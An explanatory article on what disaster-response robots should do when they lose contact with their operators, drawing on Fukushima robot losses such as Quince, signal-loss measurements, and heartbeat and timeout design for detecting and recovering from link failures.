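# What disaster-response robots should be allowed to do when they lose contact with their operators

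## The choice to be made before the robot goes in

Emergency crews send disaster-response robots into places too dangerous for people, such as damaged reactors, collapsed buildings, burnt-out factories and mines. Some run on tracks, wheels or legs and others fly, and most depend on a remote operator who watches through their cameras. Suppose a tracked robot with an arm is two floors up in a damaged building when the picture on the operator's screen freezes. The robot still has power, its motors work, and it may be standing in front of the valve it came to open. The operator pushes the joystick, gets no response, and cannot tell whether the command arrived.

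Before the mission, the crew sets the robot's fallback policy, the rules for what it does when it loses contact. The policy might have the robot stand still, drive back the way it came, keep searching, or finish a task such as turning a valve. The crew has to decide how much discretion the robot gets, meaning the range of actions it may choose among without asking a person.

### What the link carries and why it breaks

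The operator link is the radio or cable connection that carries commands to the robot and sensor data back. Schneider and Wildermuth (2019), in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, hold that a rescue robot, however autonomous, needs a link that works in both directions at once, runs without gaps or much delay, resists interference and normally has room for live video. Few disaster sites will provide one. A degraded link delivers messages late, rarely or at a low data rate, while a lost link delivers no usable messages.

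Building materials cause much of the signal loss. Holloway, Koepke and colleagues (2005) measured this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Radio Propagation Measurements During a Building Collapse*. They put radios inside a 14-storey apartment block near New Orleans and recorded the signals outside before, during and after its implosion. The standing building cut the signal by as much as 50 decibels, which leaves one hundred-thousandth of the power. For radios with most of the collapsed block on top of them, the loss was 50 to 70 decibels, and 70 decibels leaves one ten-millionth. At some spots the signal was stronger after the collapse, so a crew cannot assume that more rubble means a weaker signal.

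Underground, radio contact depends as much on the shape of the robot's route as on its length. For *RF Propagation in Mines and Tunnels*, Zhou, Plass and colleagues (2015) pulled a receiver on a cart through concrete tunnels and working mines. Signals generally fell fast over the first 10 to 50 metres and more gently after that. In one coal mine, they set the transmitter 90 metres from a right-angled corner and took the cart round it. Signals at all four test frequencies dropped almost to the noise floor, the level below which the receiver can't distinguish a signal from its own noise. Higher frequencies carried better over long straight stretches, while lower ones fell less steeply at the corner. A robot's route will usually contain both, so changing frequency is not an easy fix.

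Nobody can predict exactly where a robot will lose contact. *NeBula* (2021) describes one team's system for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in which robots searched tunnels, underground city spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks and phones. It lists several obstacles to radio contact, including scarce lines of sight, signals that reflect and scatter off the walls, and a layout that nobody knows in advance. Another entrant's report, *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021), adds shielded rooms and thick steel-reinforced concrete, which can make a stable link impossible.

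A cable avoids these problems, but Schneider and Wildermuth point out that someone has to manage the spooling and that the cable can snag on the surroundings or on the robot itself.

The usual remedy for weak radio is the relay node, a small radio left along the route to extend the link. The legged robots in *CERBERUS* (2022), an account of a third team's earlier rounds in the same contest, carried these nodes and set them down as they went. The nodes reached 100 metres in a straight tunnel, which is about the best case underground. Choosing where to drop them was difficult, because reflections off the walls can cancel one another, and a nearby node may then show a weaker signal than a distant one. The team left the choice to its human supervisor. Relay nodes let a robot go further before it loses contact, but it will still lose contact if it keeps going.

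### Who does the steering

The effect of losing the link depends on how much the robot relies on it. In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators at a German chemical plant, working from more than 200 metres away, drove a tracked robot to a valve beside a damaged reactor and pulled it open with a wire loop on the robot's arm. Two radio repeaters on nearby roofs extended the link, which gave the operators three camera views and a display of the robot's joint positions. Because the operators controlled every movement, losing the link would have left the robot with no movement commands.

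Disaster-response robots are still normally teleoperated. For *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) trained with KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency team, and found that its operators steer every robot in the fleet remotely. KHG's equipment has no autonomous functions, which the researchers attribute partly to responders' caution about technology that has not been thoroughly evaluated. Distrust can also keep crews from using autonomous functions that are available, and *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) cites it as the reason crews at Fukushima drove their robots entirely manually.

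In supervised autonomy, a person assigns tasks and the robot works out how to do them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes robots run this way in the contest's final. One supervisor used a shared map to pick an area for each robot, and the robot found its own path through it. When a robot could not manage a staircase alone, the supervisor gave it a point on the map to head for. If the link is lost, the crew can no longer watch the robot or correct its mistakes, but the robot can still finish its current task.

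Full autonomy means that the robot completes its mission with no human help. There is no clear example from rescue work. Team MARBLE came close in the same final, where it took third place. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) report in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* that the supervisor intervened five times during the fleet's 60-minute run. The team designed its robots to continue the mission without contact and to treat any contact as a bonus.

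These terms describe who steers while the link works, not what the robot may do once the link is lost. A robot that can explore alone may still have orders to stop or turn back. In its first practice run at the final, the CERBERUS team let one robot explore beyond radio range. The robots were just as capable in the second run, but the team barred all of them from doing so because it wanted every machine available for the round that counted.

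### Four options

The most cautious option is to stop or hold, which means halting for a ground robot and hovering or landing for a drone. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists a protective stop among the right responses when the operator can no longer command the system, and calls for a robot to stay in a safe state if its handover to a person has failed. A safe state is the condition in which a particular robot is least likely to do harm, such as standing still or landed, so it depends on the robot. For example, NIST's 2008 terminology for unmanned systems defines an emergency stop as an operator's command that cuts power to everything that moves, and notes that an aircraft may be able to use one only on the ground. Stopping leaves the robot almost no discretion, because it only has to detect that contact is lost and then take one action.

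The next option is for the robot to go back until it regains contact, usually by retracing its path. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* describes a mode in which a robot that strayed out of range backtracked to a point with a connection. The robot in *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) turned back only after more than ten minutes without contact with its base. Retracing gives the robot more discretion than stopping does, because it moves through the building with nobody watching and must judge whether the way back is still passable. But it covers only ground it has already crossed, and the aim is to put a person back in charge.

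A crew can also let the robot keep searching within limits. The most common limit is a time budget, which sets how long the robot may work out of contact before it must turn back. Another is a geofence, a boundary on the map that it must not cross. CERBERUS also had a mode of this kind, in which the supervisor sent a robot into unknown territory beyond radio range with a set time to return. This gives the robot much more discretion, because it picks which openings to enter and decides whether a floor it has never touched looks safe to cross, and no one can veto its choices. But the crew may get a map of places that no radio signal reaches.

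The last option lets the robot continue physical work, such as opening a valve, shifting debris or setting down equipment. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) reports a small test of this for mining. A robot arm lifted a second robot into position and sent it a message to begin, and then the wireless connection went down. The second robot carried on with its tasks, waited for the network to return and reported that it had finished. It had lost contact with another machine rather than with an operator, and its job was a fixed sequence, so the test shows only that a robot can complete a scripted task while out of contact.

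A scripted task like that one may require fewer decisions from the robot than an hour of exploring. Physical work still belongs at the far end of the scale, because the robot may change the building, sometimes permanently. The reactor at the German plant might have held shock-sensitive condensate, which could have detonated when the valve turned. Probably no crew would have let a robot finish that job unwatched.

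A policy can also combine the options. The ten-minute rule in *An Addendum to NeBula* amounts to searching for a while and then retreating, and a crew could add an instruction to halt if the way back is blocked.

### Why the crew cannot leave it until later

The robot must already hold the rule for what to do when it loses contact, because a new instruction would have to travel over the link that has just failed. So would an emergency stop sent by radio.

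The choice of equipment can limit the options even earlier. Lichtenfeld and colleagues had a module for their robot with a laser scanner, depth and thermal cameras, and computers that could run search and exploration software. They removed it before the mission because it needed a Wi-Fi connection that they had no time to set up over that distance, and because it was not sealed against rain or corrosive air. That left the robot with the manufacturer's cameras and direct steering. If a robot equipped this way loses contact, it can probably do little except stop, because it has no map to follow home and no software to search with. The crew had therefore made most of the choice before they drove the robot towards the building, whether or not they saw it as a choice.

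An operator under strain, looking at a frozen picture, is also badly placed to work out what the robot should do and how long to wait for it. Chiou and colleagues took part in a mock nuclear task in which trainees drove a robot through a door, picked up a battery-sized object and sealed it in a container. Runs lasted about 65 minutes on average, two of the three trainees needed extra help, and the strain showed in a growing number of needless movements. Other people need the answer in advance too. A team about to climb the stairs has to know whether a robot that has lost contact will stay where it is or come down towards them.

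The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, loss of or damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. In a disaster, the first concern is the people at risk, who include anyone trapped inside and the responders outside. A moving robot could strike trapped people or bring debris down on them, and a halted robot will not find them. Responders may have to go in after the robot or stand within reach of whatever it sets off.

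The robot itself is a smaller consideration. Chiou and colleagues note that crews can treat robots as consumables where radiation is high. A crew with only one suitable robot may be less willing to do so, and at the German plant the other available robots were too big and heavy for the job.

The robot's unsent data and the route it takes are also at stake, though they fit less easily under the Pentagon's definition. A robot that explores beyond radio range stores its map and any survivor sightings until it reconnects, so if it never comes back, the crew loses the machine and learns nothing from the trip. Chiou and colleagues warn that robots tend to break down under high radiation and may then block the passage for later missions. In a narrow stairwell, a robot that stops and waits as instructed can block the way just as much as a broken one.

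## What link failures have cost at Fukushima and other disaster sites

The best-documented case of a disaster robot lost to a broken link is Quince, a small tracked machine that Japanese researchers built to search wrecked buildings. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions tore open several buildings. Radiation kept people out of much of what remained, and TEPCO sent Quince into the reactor buildings that year. Quince was designed to stop if it lost contact with its operators, and it did, but TEPCO still lost the robot.

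### Why Quince went in on a cable

Quince could run on radio, and in mid-April 2011 its developers tested whether radio would work inside a reactor building. Chubu Electric let them into the building of a reactor awaiting decommissioning at the Hamaoka nuclear plant. Eiji Koyanagi, one of the developers, describes the tests in *災害対応ロボットの実用化と課題* (2012), a Japanese article on putting disaster robots into service. The team tried every radio that Quince carried, along with UHF sets and equipment whose use Japan normally restricts, but got a usable signal only where the two antennas were in sight of each other. To drive a robot all over the building by radio, they would have had to install several hundred antennas. That number is not unrealistic, since power companies already fit 100 to 250 antennas in such buildings so that staff can use cordless phones.

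The team then tested optical fibre, network cable and other options. The cable had to be 500 metres long, light and compact enough for a small robot to carry, tough, and quick to obtain. It also had to carry more than 30 megabits per second, because Quince had seven cameras. They chose twisted-pair wire with VDSL, a technology for sending broadband over telephone lines.

The Quince team also worried about radiation. Shielding heavy enough to be effective would have severely hampered a small robot, so they tested the robot's ordinary commercial electronics by exposing them to a cobalt source for two five-hour sessions. Most of the parts still worked after 200 sieverts. One laser scanner stopped responding at about 124 sieverts, and a camera lost its colours at about 169 and would not restart. Koyanagi estimated that a three-hour mission would expose the robot to less than a tenth of one sievert.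 The team tested only one sample of each part, which he admits is thin evidence, but the margin was so large that they left the shielding off.

### Six missions and a broken cable

Quince's cable broke on its sixth mission at Fukushima. fuRo, the robotics centre at the Chiba Institute of Technology that helped build the robot, lists all six missions in *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2*, a set of slides from January 2012. The Japanese industry ministry, METI, gives the same dates in *運用実績の収集・アーカイブ化* (2013), its record of the robots used at the plant. *Japan's Robots*, an article on the website nippon.com, wrongly says that Quince vanished on its "maiden operation".

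The first mission, on 24 June 2011, did fail, which may be where the confusion started. Quince was supposed to put a water gauge in the flooded basement of unit 2, and METI blames the failure partly on the crew not knowing exactly how wide the stairs were. (In *Nuclearized Robotics*, Shinji Kawatsuma of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency places this mission at unit 3, but the developers and the ministry both give unit 2.) On 8 July the robot took dust samples on the upper floors of unit 2. On 26 July it went to inspect cooling pipes on the second floor of unit 3, but obstacles on the stairs cut the job short. Two missions in late September measured radiation on the ground floors of both units.

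On 20 October Quince went further than it ever had, climbing from the first floor of unit 2 to the fifth. It checked equipment on the third floor and filmed the area around the fuel pool. On the way back across the third floor, its cable caught on part of the building. The winding mechanism overloaded and the cable snapped. *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor*, a report by Asahi Asia & Japan Watch, also describes the robot getting stuck before it lost contact.

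Quince's software stopped all its motors within one second of losing contact with the operator. Koyanagi explains that a robot cut off from its operator could, in the worst case, run out of control, but he also notes that a stopped robot cannot return.

Nobody went to fetch the robot from the third floor, where, according to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO had measured up to 40 millisieverts an hour. *２号機原子炉建屋オペレーティングフロアの状況調査* (2012), TEPCO's plan for its next robot survey of the building, allowed 4.5 millisieverts for each worker who had to go inside to cut the cable. At 40 millisieverts an hour, a worker would have received that dose in under seven minutes.

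Quince had been sending its pictures and readings down the cable as it went, so the crew lost the robot but very little information. The day after the loss, TEPCO issued a map of radiation and temperature on all five floors, with the robot's stopping place marked on it.

### What the developers changed

Quince 2 and Quince 3 reached the plant in February 2012. Their cable winders were fully automatic, unlike the first robot's. fuRo also lists a faster data link, a simpler controller and a redesigned operator's screen with warnings. The developers kept the one-second stop and gave each robot a radio so that one could rescue the other.

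Koyanagi describes a procedure in which one robot does the mission while another waits near the operators. If the first robot loses its cable, the operators drive the second one, on its own cable, to a nearby spot and connect the two by radio. They then steer both robots back using the second robot's cable. Because that cable now carries traffic for two robots, the software cuts the data to the minimum needed for driving.

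Sending a second robot on a cable to restore radio contact addresses the problem found at Hamaoka, where radio worked only between antennas in sight of each other. The second robot can usually drive to within sight of the stranded one. This also gives a reason for the rule to stop, since a robot that stays put is easier to find. But the method requires a spare robot, an operator with time to drive it, and a stranded robot with charge left in a battery that lasts about three hours. The second robot's cable could also snag on the same floor as the first one did.

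METI records that the developers originally designed Quince 1 to work in a pair too, trailing the cable while another Quince, connected by radio, went ahead of it. At the plant, TEPCO used the cabled robot alone.

Nobody seems to have needed the rescue procedure for Quince 2 or 3. The ministry lists six missions for the pair up to November 2012, none with a lost cable. In June 2012 a Quince repeated the survey of unit 2's fifth floor, on which TEPCO had lost the first robot, and returned. Doors stopped the robots more often than cables did. Chiba Institute of Technology's *過酷災害対応ロボットRosemary* (2012) reports that the robots could not enter one room in unit 3 because the explosion had blown its door inwards, and that in unit 1 a Quince working with another robot could not open a door.

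### How the other robots stayed in contact

Radio was good enough for controlling machines outdoors at Fukushima. Hajime Asama, a University of Tokyo roboticist who advised on the response, describes in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima* (2021) how crews used a wireless network to steer the booms of concrete pumps that poured water on the reactors. Remote-controlled diggers and dump trucks cleared about 20,000 cubic metres of rubble in seven months.

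The first robots inside the reactor buildings were two PackBots, American military machines that began entering on 17 April 2011. Their operators controlled them by radio from close to the buildings, and METI describes two robots as the standard team, partly so that one could support the other's communications. An anonymous operator kept a diary, which *IEEE Spectrum* translated in *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*. By May the crew was training with a reel of about 300 metres of optical fibre, because managers did not trust radio on the stairs. By June one PackBot was pulling a network cable into the building and acting as a radio base for a second robot that went deeper.

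On 23 June the crew nearly lost both robots because of that arrangement. They had laid the cable along a road and set out traffic cones to protect it. An employee from their company's headquarters moved the cones, ignored people telling him to stop, and drove a four-tonne truck over the cable two or three times. The connection dropped each time but came back because the cable was lying in soft mud and ash. The operator was certain that both robots would have been stranded if the cable had broken.

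Researchers had also been working on combining cable and radio for rescue robots in general. *Development of Communication Technology for Search and Rescue Robots*, by Hada and Takizawa, describes a network of this kind, which they used to steer robots from about 700 metres away in trials in places such as underground shopping streets.

### What a cable solves and what it adds

A cable carries far more data than a weak radio signal, and concrete does not interfere with it. At Fukushima, a cable also let engineers move the motor-drive electronics of JAEA-3, a survey robot that entered unit 2 in September 2011, off the robot and into the control station 50 metres away. Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama (2017), in *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system*, report that this greatly raised the robot's resistance to radiation. The design also means that if the cable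 were severed, the robot could not turn its wheels, and no fallback policy could make it do anything but stop.

Cables at the Fukushima plant ran from 50 to 500 metres, and each robot had to carry or drag its own. Kawatsuma's review of the emergency phase noted that the cables limited the robots' mobility. Drivers had to avoid running over them, which was awkward with a robot that climbed stairs backwards and had to turn round on a small landing.

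A winder takes up slack so that the cable does not lie in loops that could catch on something, but the winder itself can fail. In November 2012 TEPCO planned to inspect unit 3 with three robots. FRIGO-MA would run on a cable, a PackBot would use FRIGO-MA as a radio relay, and Quince 2 would stand by as rescuer. FRIGO-MA's winder broke down, so it never took part, and the other two did the job. A month later, in unit 2, the cable of a small tethered Toshiba vehicle was touching an obstacle. The vehicle was not strong enough to pull out more cable, and the operators could no longer control the winder.

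Topy Industries' Survey Runner robot lost its cable link on 11 July 2012, even though it had an automatic winder for its 400 metres of optical fibre. It was in the basement of unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi, in the room that holds the reactor's ring-shaped pressure-suppression chamber, and had already done nearly all the filming and radiation measurement that TEPCO wanted. The robot and the sound recorder it carried were still there when METI compiled its record the following year.

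The Survey Runner was the second robot lost to a cable within nine months, and it was lost after Quince's developers had published their remedy. Koyanagi had written two months earlier that the Survey Runner carried the same rescue system. The ministry's account mentions no rescue attempt. Carrying the equipment was evidently not enough, but it is unknown whether the crew lacked a second robot, a clear route or the time.

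### Losses that had nothing to do with the link

Kawatsuma counts more than 20 robots and several tens of operations during the emergency phase, which ended in December 2011. Two robots did not come back, and radiation caused no accidents. Kawatsuma does not name the two in the slides, but one must be Quince 1 and the other is probably the T-Hawk.

The T-Hawk, a small American drone that hovers on a ducted fan, was sampling the air above an opening in the unit 2 building on 24 June 2011 when it had engine trouble and came down on the roof. The crew used a concrete pump truck to look at it and saw it lying on its side with no obvious damage. It is fair to list it with Quince as a lost robot, as people sometimes do, but the two cases have little in common because even a perfect radio link would not have restarted the T-Hawk's engine.

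Toshiba's four-legged walking robot had a similar accident in December 2012. It caught a foot in a metal grating, twisted, lost its balance and could not carry on. To fix this, the engineers laid steel plates over the grating and changed the walking software.

Most of the later losses happened inside the containment vessels, the thick steel and concrete shells around the reactors, which robots enter on cables through narrow pipes. The first robot, a 60-centimetre machine that could change shape, entered unit 1 on 10 April 2015. IBTimes UK reported in *Hitachi GE robot snake in Fukushima Daiichi* that operators lost control of it that afternoon, after 14 of the 18 planned inspections. TEPCO attributed this to a track caught in the floor grating rather than a link failure. In February 2017, a robot nicknamed Scorpion stalled in unit 2 when debris jammed its tracks, and TEPCO cut its cable and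 left it there. A week earlier, the crew had pulled out a cleaning robot after about two hours because radiation was ruining its camera picture.

That cleaning robot is a warning to anyone writing a rule about lost contact, because a camera killed by radiation and a broken link can look much the same to an operator. Asama showed how gradual the damage can be in *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (2024). In a test with a gamma source, four cameras failed one at a time, after 23, 54, 82 and 94 minutes. Software that combined their pictures into a view from above kept working with the remaining cameras.

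In the same talk, Asama lists the reasons crews could not recover robots. The direct causes are communication failures, operators' mistakes and radiation damage. The more general causes are that the robots were prototypes and that nobody knew what the buildings were like inside. For communication failures, Asama proposes combining cable with radio and installing wireless networks in the buildings. Both measures are meant to maintain the link, and neither addresses what the robot should do once the link is lost. That gap is surprising after more than a decade of stranded robots, but it may reflect the nature of the work, which is slow, closely watched and done among objects that a robot should not hit.

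TEPCO's recent attempts to sample the melted fuel avoid the problem in another way, by using equipment that stays attached to something outside. In September 2024 the cameras on a long extending rod stopped sending pictures from inside unit 2. TEPCO suspended the work, replaced the cameras and retrieved its first sample in November, then a second in April 2025. The robotic arm intended for the same job is 18 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and can lift only 10 kilograms. Such equipment is cumbersome, but a crew that loses the picture can still pull it back.

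### The record outside Japan

Rescue robots had their first real trial at the World Trade Center in September 2001. Crews mostly used robots small enough to fit into gaps in the rubble, with cables that people could use to pull them out. A larger, radio-controlled robot lost contact inside the debris, and the crew never recovered it, even though it had a safety rope.

Robots in mines also have to cope with water, mud and gas. After the explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine in November 2010, the army sent in a bomb-disposal robot. It broke down about 550 metres along the entrance tunnel when water got into it. As with the T-Hawk, a lost link did not cause the failure.

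The best-known figures on how often such robots fail come from *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field*, a 2005 paper by Jennifer Carlson and Murphy that drew on ten studies covering 15 models of ground robot in search-and-rescue or military use. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. The most common source of failure varied between studies. In one, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, and in another, 54 per cent were in the control system. Recurring complaints included short radio range and too little bandwidth for video.

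If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot that averages 20 hours between them has about a 14 per cent chance of one during a three-hour mission like Quince's, and a robot that averages six hours has about a 39 per cent chance. Many of those faults would be minor, and these robots are old models now. But a crew that lets its robot work out of contact for another hour also gives it another hour in which to break down where nobody can see it.

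### Which robots could have come back alone

Quince 1 is the best candidate for a robot that autonomy could have saved. It had been driving normally minutes before its cable broke, and its radiation dose was far below the level that had damaged parts in the tests. But it had no means of finding its own way. Its operators had steered it through five floors using camera images, and a three-dimensional scanner came only with Quince 3. With a stored map and software for retracing its route, Quince 1 might have reached the stairs, provided that the broken cable had left it free to move. It would then have had to get down two flights unaided, with a loose end of cable somewhere near its tracks.

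The PackBots look less likely to have made it back on their own. Their operator found that the direction display, which was set by satellite outdoors, became useless inside. On 3 June 2011, two of them almost failed to get out of unit 1 even with people driving. The way out was uphill over a slippery, dusty floor, and the operators needed several run-ups and a lot of jostling to get the robots up it. A PackBot told only to go back the way it came would probably have ended up spinning its tracks at the bottom.

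No fallback policy could have helped the T-Hawk, the walking robot, the two machines stuck in the containment vessels or the robot at Pike River, because they could not move. Too little is on record to say whether one could have helped the Survey Runner.

Quince's operators might also have been able to act before the link failed, because the connection still worked while the cable was caught and the winder was straining. The screen on later Quinces shows how much cable the robot has unwound, according to Nuclear Engineering International's August 2012 profile, and the developers added warnings to it. An operator who notices a snag in time can still stop the robot, back it up and free the cable, without the robot having to decide anything.

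## Recognising a lost link and a restored one

Quince could stop within a second of losing its operators only because its software could detect the loss. A lack of driving commands does not prove that the link has failed, because an operator who lets go of the joystick to study a picture sends none either. A robot that relied only on commands would treat that pause as a broken cable. The usual solution is the heartbeat, a small message sent at fixed intervals to show that the link works. When heartbeats stop arriving, the robot starts timing how long they have been missing.

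### What a heartbeat proves

Many drones and their ground stations exchange messages in a shared format called MAVLink. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* sets no fixed timeout, but notes that equipment on radio links typically sends one heartbeat a second and treats the other end as disconnected after four or five misses. Timeouts vary widely. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* gives a default of five seconds for its open-source multi-rotor drone software. An underwater vehicle described in *Safety Setup Page (Failsafes)* reacts after 2.5 seconds, while a drone described in DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* turns back after 60 seconds.

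A vehicle can receive heartbeats when nobody is in control. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* explains that this programming library for drones keeps sending heartbeats even if the operator's program has frozen. The optional watchdog stops them unless the program keeps confirming that it is running. The link can also fail in one direction, so that the operator's heartbeats reach the vehicle but nothing comes back. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a setting that reacts when the radio reports that the ground station is no longer receiving the aircraft's signal.

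The four-legged robot Spot uses a stricter test. In Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the robot sends the operator's computer a number, and the computer must return it with every bit flipped. The robot resets its timer only if the answer is correct. A correct answer shows that messages are travelling both ways and that a working program is handling them.

Signal strength can give an earlier warning. Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *ACHORD*, describe the radio network that the NeBula team used in the Subterranean Challenge. Each robot measured the ratio of signal to noise on its links, and rated its route to the base by the weakest hop. A ratio of 20 decibels or more counted as strong. At zero the robot nominally had no contact, though the odd message might still get through. Robots could use the falling figure to drop a relay node before they lost the signal. (CERBERUS's backtracking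 mode needed a connection check too.)

But data can fail to arrive even when the signal is strong, because the network may be congested. ACHORD's robots therefore kept each important message in a queue until the receiver acknowledged it. A growing queue meant that data was not getting through.

### Losing commands and losing pictures

The operator link can fail in one direction while still working in the other, and each failure needs its own response. If commands stop arriving, the robot has to act by itself, because the operator may be watching it drive towards a hole, unable to stop it. If the pictures stop but commands still get through, the operator can halt the robot or ask for smaller images. The robot should perhaps slow down then, when its data goes unacknowledged, but it has no reason to return home.

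Video is likely to fail first on a weak link because it needs far more capacity than commands do. The organisers of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge simulated a weak link by keeping a slow channel open and letting high-rate data through only in bursts. Heartbeats from the robot also help the operator recognise a camera failure, like those at Fukushima. If heartbeats keep arriving on time while the screen stays black, the operator should suspect the camera or the video channel before the whole link.

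PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for another open-source drone autopilot, describes separate timers for loss of the steering controls and loss of the data link. The steering timer has to be short because the drone keeps following the last stick position until the timer runs out. A tracked robot last told to drive forward has the same problem. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* advises programmers to send Spot short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the sender fails.

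Daniel Snider gives similar advice about a program he wrote for student-built rovers. The program pings the base station and, when enough pings fail, stops the rover or drives it home. It waits three seconds between checks, and Snider tells users they are better off with motor software that sets the speed to zero when commands stop coming.

A teleoperated robot needs two time limits. After the first, which should be a second or less, the robot cancels the last steering command. After the second, which can be longer, it treats the link as lost and starts its fallback policy. A robot driving itself to a point on the map needs only the second limit, because it does not rely on a joystick.

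### How many misses to allow

Suppose a robot is driving itself at 0.5 metres a second and is sent one heartbeat a second over a link that loses 20% of them at random. If the robot declares the link lost after five misses in a row, it will raise a false alarm whenever one heartbeat arrives and the next five do not. The chance of that at any given second is 0.8 × 0.2⁵, or 0.000256, which gives about 0.9 false alarms an hour. When the link really does fail, the robot travels 2.5 metres before it reacts.

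With a trigger of ten misses, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.8 × 0.2¹⁰ × 3,600, or about 0.0003 an hour, which is one in roughly 3,400 hours. The robot would travel another 2.5 metres before it registered the lost link. On these figures, the longer trigger looks like an easy choice.

The calculation assumes that heartbeat losses are independent, but in a damaged building they rarely are. A robot that turns a corner loses successive heartbeats for the same reason, and a slow robot can stay for some time in a spot where reflections cancel the signal. Congestion also delays many messages at once.

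Suppose the link still loses 20% of heartbeats, but in blocks that have a one-in-five chance of ending each second and so last five seconds on average. An hour then contains 144 blocks. About 41% of them last for at least five heartbeats and 13% for at least ten.

| Misses before the robot reacts | Distance travelled at 0.5 m/s | False alarms per hour, random losses | False alarms per hour, losses in blocks |
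|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 m | 0.9 | 59 |
| 10 | 5 m | 0.0003 | 19 |
| 60 | 30 m | practically none | 0.0003 |

The average loss is the same in both columns, yet the ten-miss trigger goes from one false alarm in several months to one every three minutes. Each false alarm is a real gap in which no commands got through, but the link came back without help, and a robot that headed home each time would get little done. To choose a sensible trigger, a crew therefore needs to know how long the gaps last as well as the average loss rate.

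Late heartbeats also cause trouble. In the forum thread *Incoming MAVLink data handling*, one developer traced a dropped connection to a heartbeat that arrived a fraction of a second after the deadline. MAVSDK's manual similarly warns that a program should confirm it is running at least twice per timeout period, because one slightly late confirmation can otherwise cause a missed heartbeat.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the robot does next. Randy Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, worried that a proposed five-second trigger would make drones return or land unexpectedly. Even stopping can be dangerous in traffic. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a remotely driven car that brakes to a standstill when it loses its connection, starting from about 186,000 scenes based on recorded city traffic. The car behind often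 ran into it. The simulation was not meant to predict real accident rates, and a rescue robot seldom has a car behind it, but a second robot or a firefighter may be following it up the stairs.

### Slow down, hold, then act

A crew can give the robot several timers, with mild responses when the short ones expire and drastic responses when the long ones do. This avoids having to choose between the 59 needless reactions an hour and the 30 metres of unsupervised driving in the table.

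In the example, the robot could drop to half speed after two missed heartbeats, hold after five and start its fallback journey or search after 60. This would cut the distance it travels before stopping from 2.5 metres to 1.75. If heartbeats were lost in blocks, it would still hold 59 times an hour, but if it moved off at the next heartbeat, each hold would last about five seconds, a total of about five minutes an hour. The robot would start home needlessly only once in thousands of hours.

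Commercial systems already work in stages, though they usually skip the slowing-down stage. By default, PX4 puts a drone into a hold before most emergency actions so that the user has time to notice and intervene. The manual suggests a longer hold for long-range flights, where contact comes and goes. Aeroplanes running ArduPilot circle first, partly because turning may help the aerial pick up the signal again, and fly back to the launch point only if the signal does not return.

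Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets a programmer attach actions to timers on its Spot robot. In its example, the robot records the event after 10 seconds without a check-in, begins to return after 15, cuts power to its motors after 25 and switches off after 60. The example shows how the timers work, but these settings would be a poor policy for a reactor building. Unless a check-in got through, the robot would have ten seconds to walk back before its motors stopped, and could end up blocking the stairs. Each timer has to leave enough time for the previous action to finish.

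### When contact comes back

A restored link may soon fail again. The underwater vehicle described in *Safety Setup Page (Failsafes)* clears its alarm as soon as one heartbeat arrives, then repeats its emergency action if the heartbeats stop again. On a link that loses 80% of heartbeats at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will arrive in any five seconds. The vehicle would therefore keep reporting restored contact over a link too unreliable for anyone to steer by.

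The test for restored contact should be harder to pass than the test for staying in contact. Requiring ten heartbeats in a row would be too strict, because the link in the worked example that loses 20% at random would take about 42 seconds on average to pass. Requiring eight of the last ten is better. The link that loses 20% passes this test about 68% of the time in any ten seconds, while the link that loses 80% passes less than once in 10,000 tries.

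ACHORD used a similar gap between its two limits. A robot with more than 300 kilobytes of unsent data stopped exploring and headed for the nearest place with a strong signal. It resumed exploring once the queue fell below 200 kilobytes, even if it had not yet reached that place. If the queue had not shrunk after 60 seconds of waiting there, the robot moved to a place with a strong signal closer to the base. With a single limit, a robot near the boundary could have kept turning back and forth.

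The robot also needs a rule for who is in charge after contact returns. ArduPilot's aeroplane software automatically returns the aircraft to its previous mode after a short loss. After a long one, the aircraft continues its emergency action until the pilot changes mode, and ArduPilot's copter software does the same after any loss of contact with the ground station. The pilot who started the thread *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?* liked having to change mode because control never came back at an unexpected moment. But this pilot had just wrecked a new plane and blamed the software for applying the rule inconsistently.

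Automated road vehicles follow a similar sequence. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), which draws on expert interviews, the vehicle alerts a remote operator while it brings itself to a safe state. The operator connects and assesses the situation before taking over, typically with the vehicle at a standstill.

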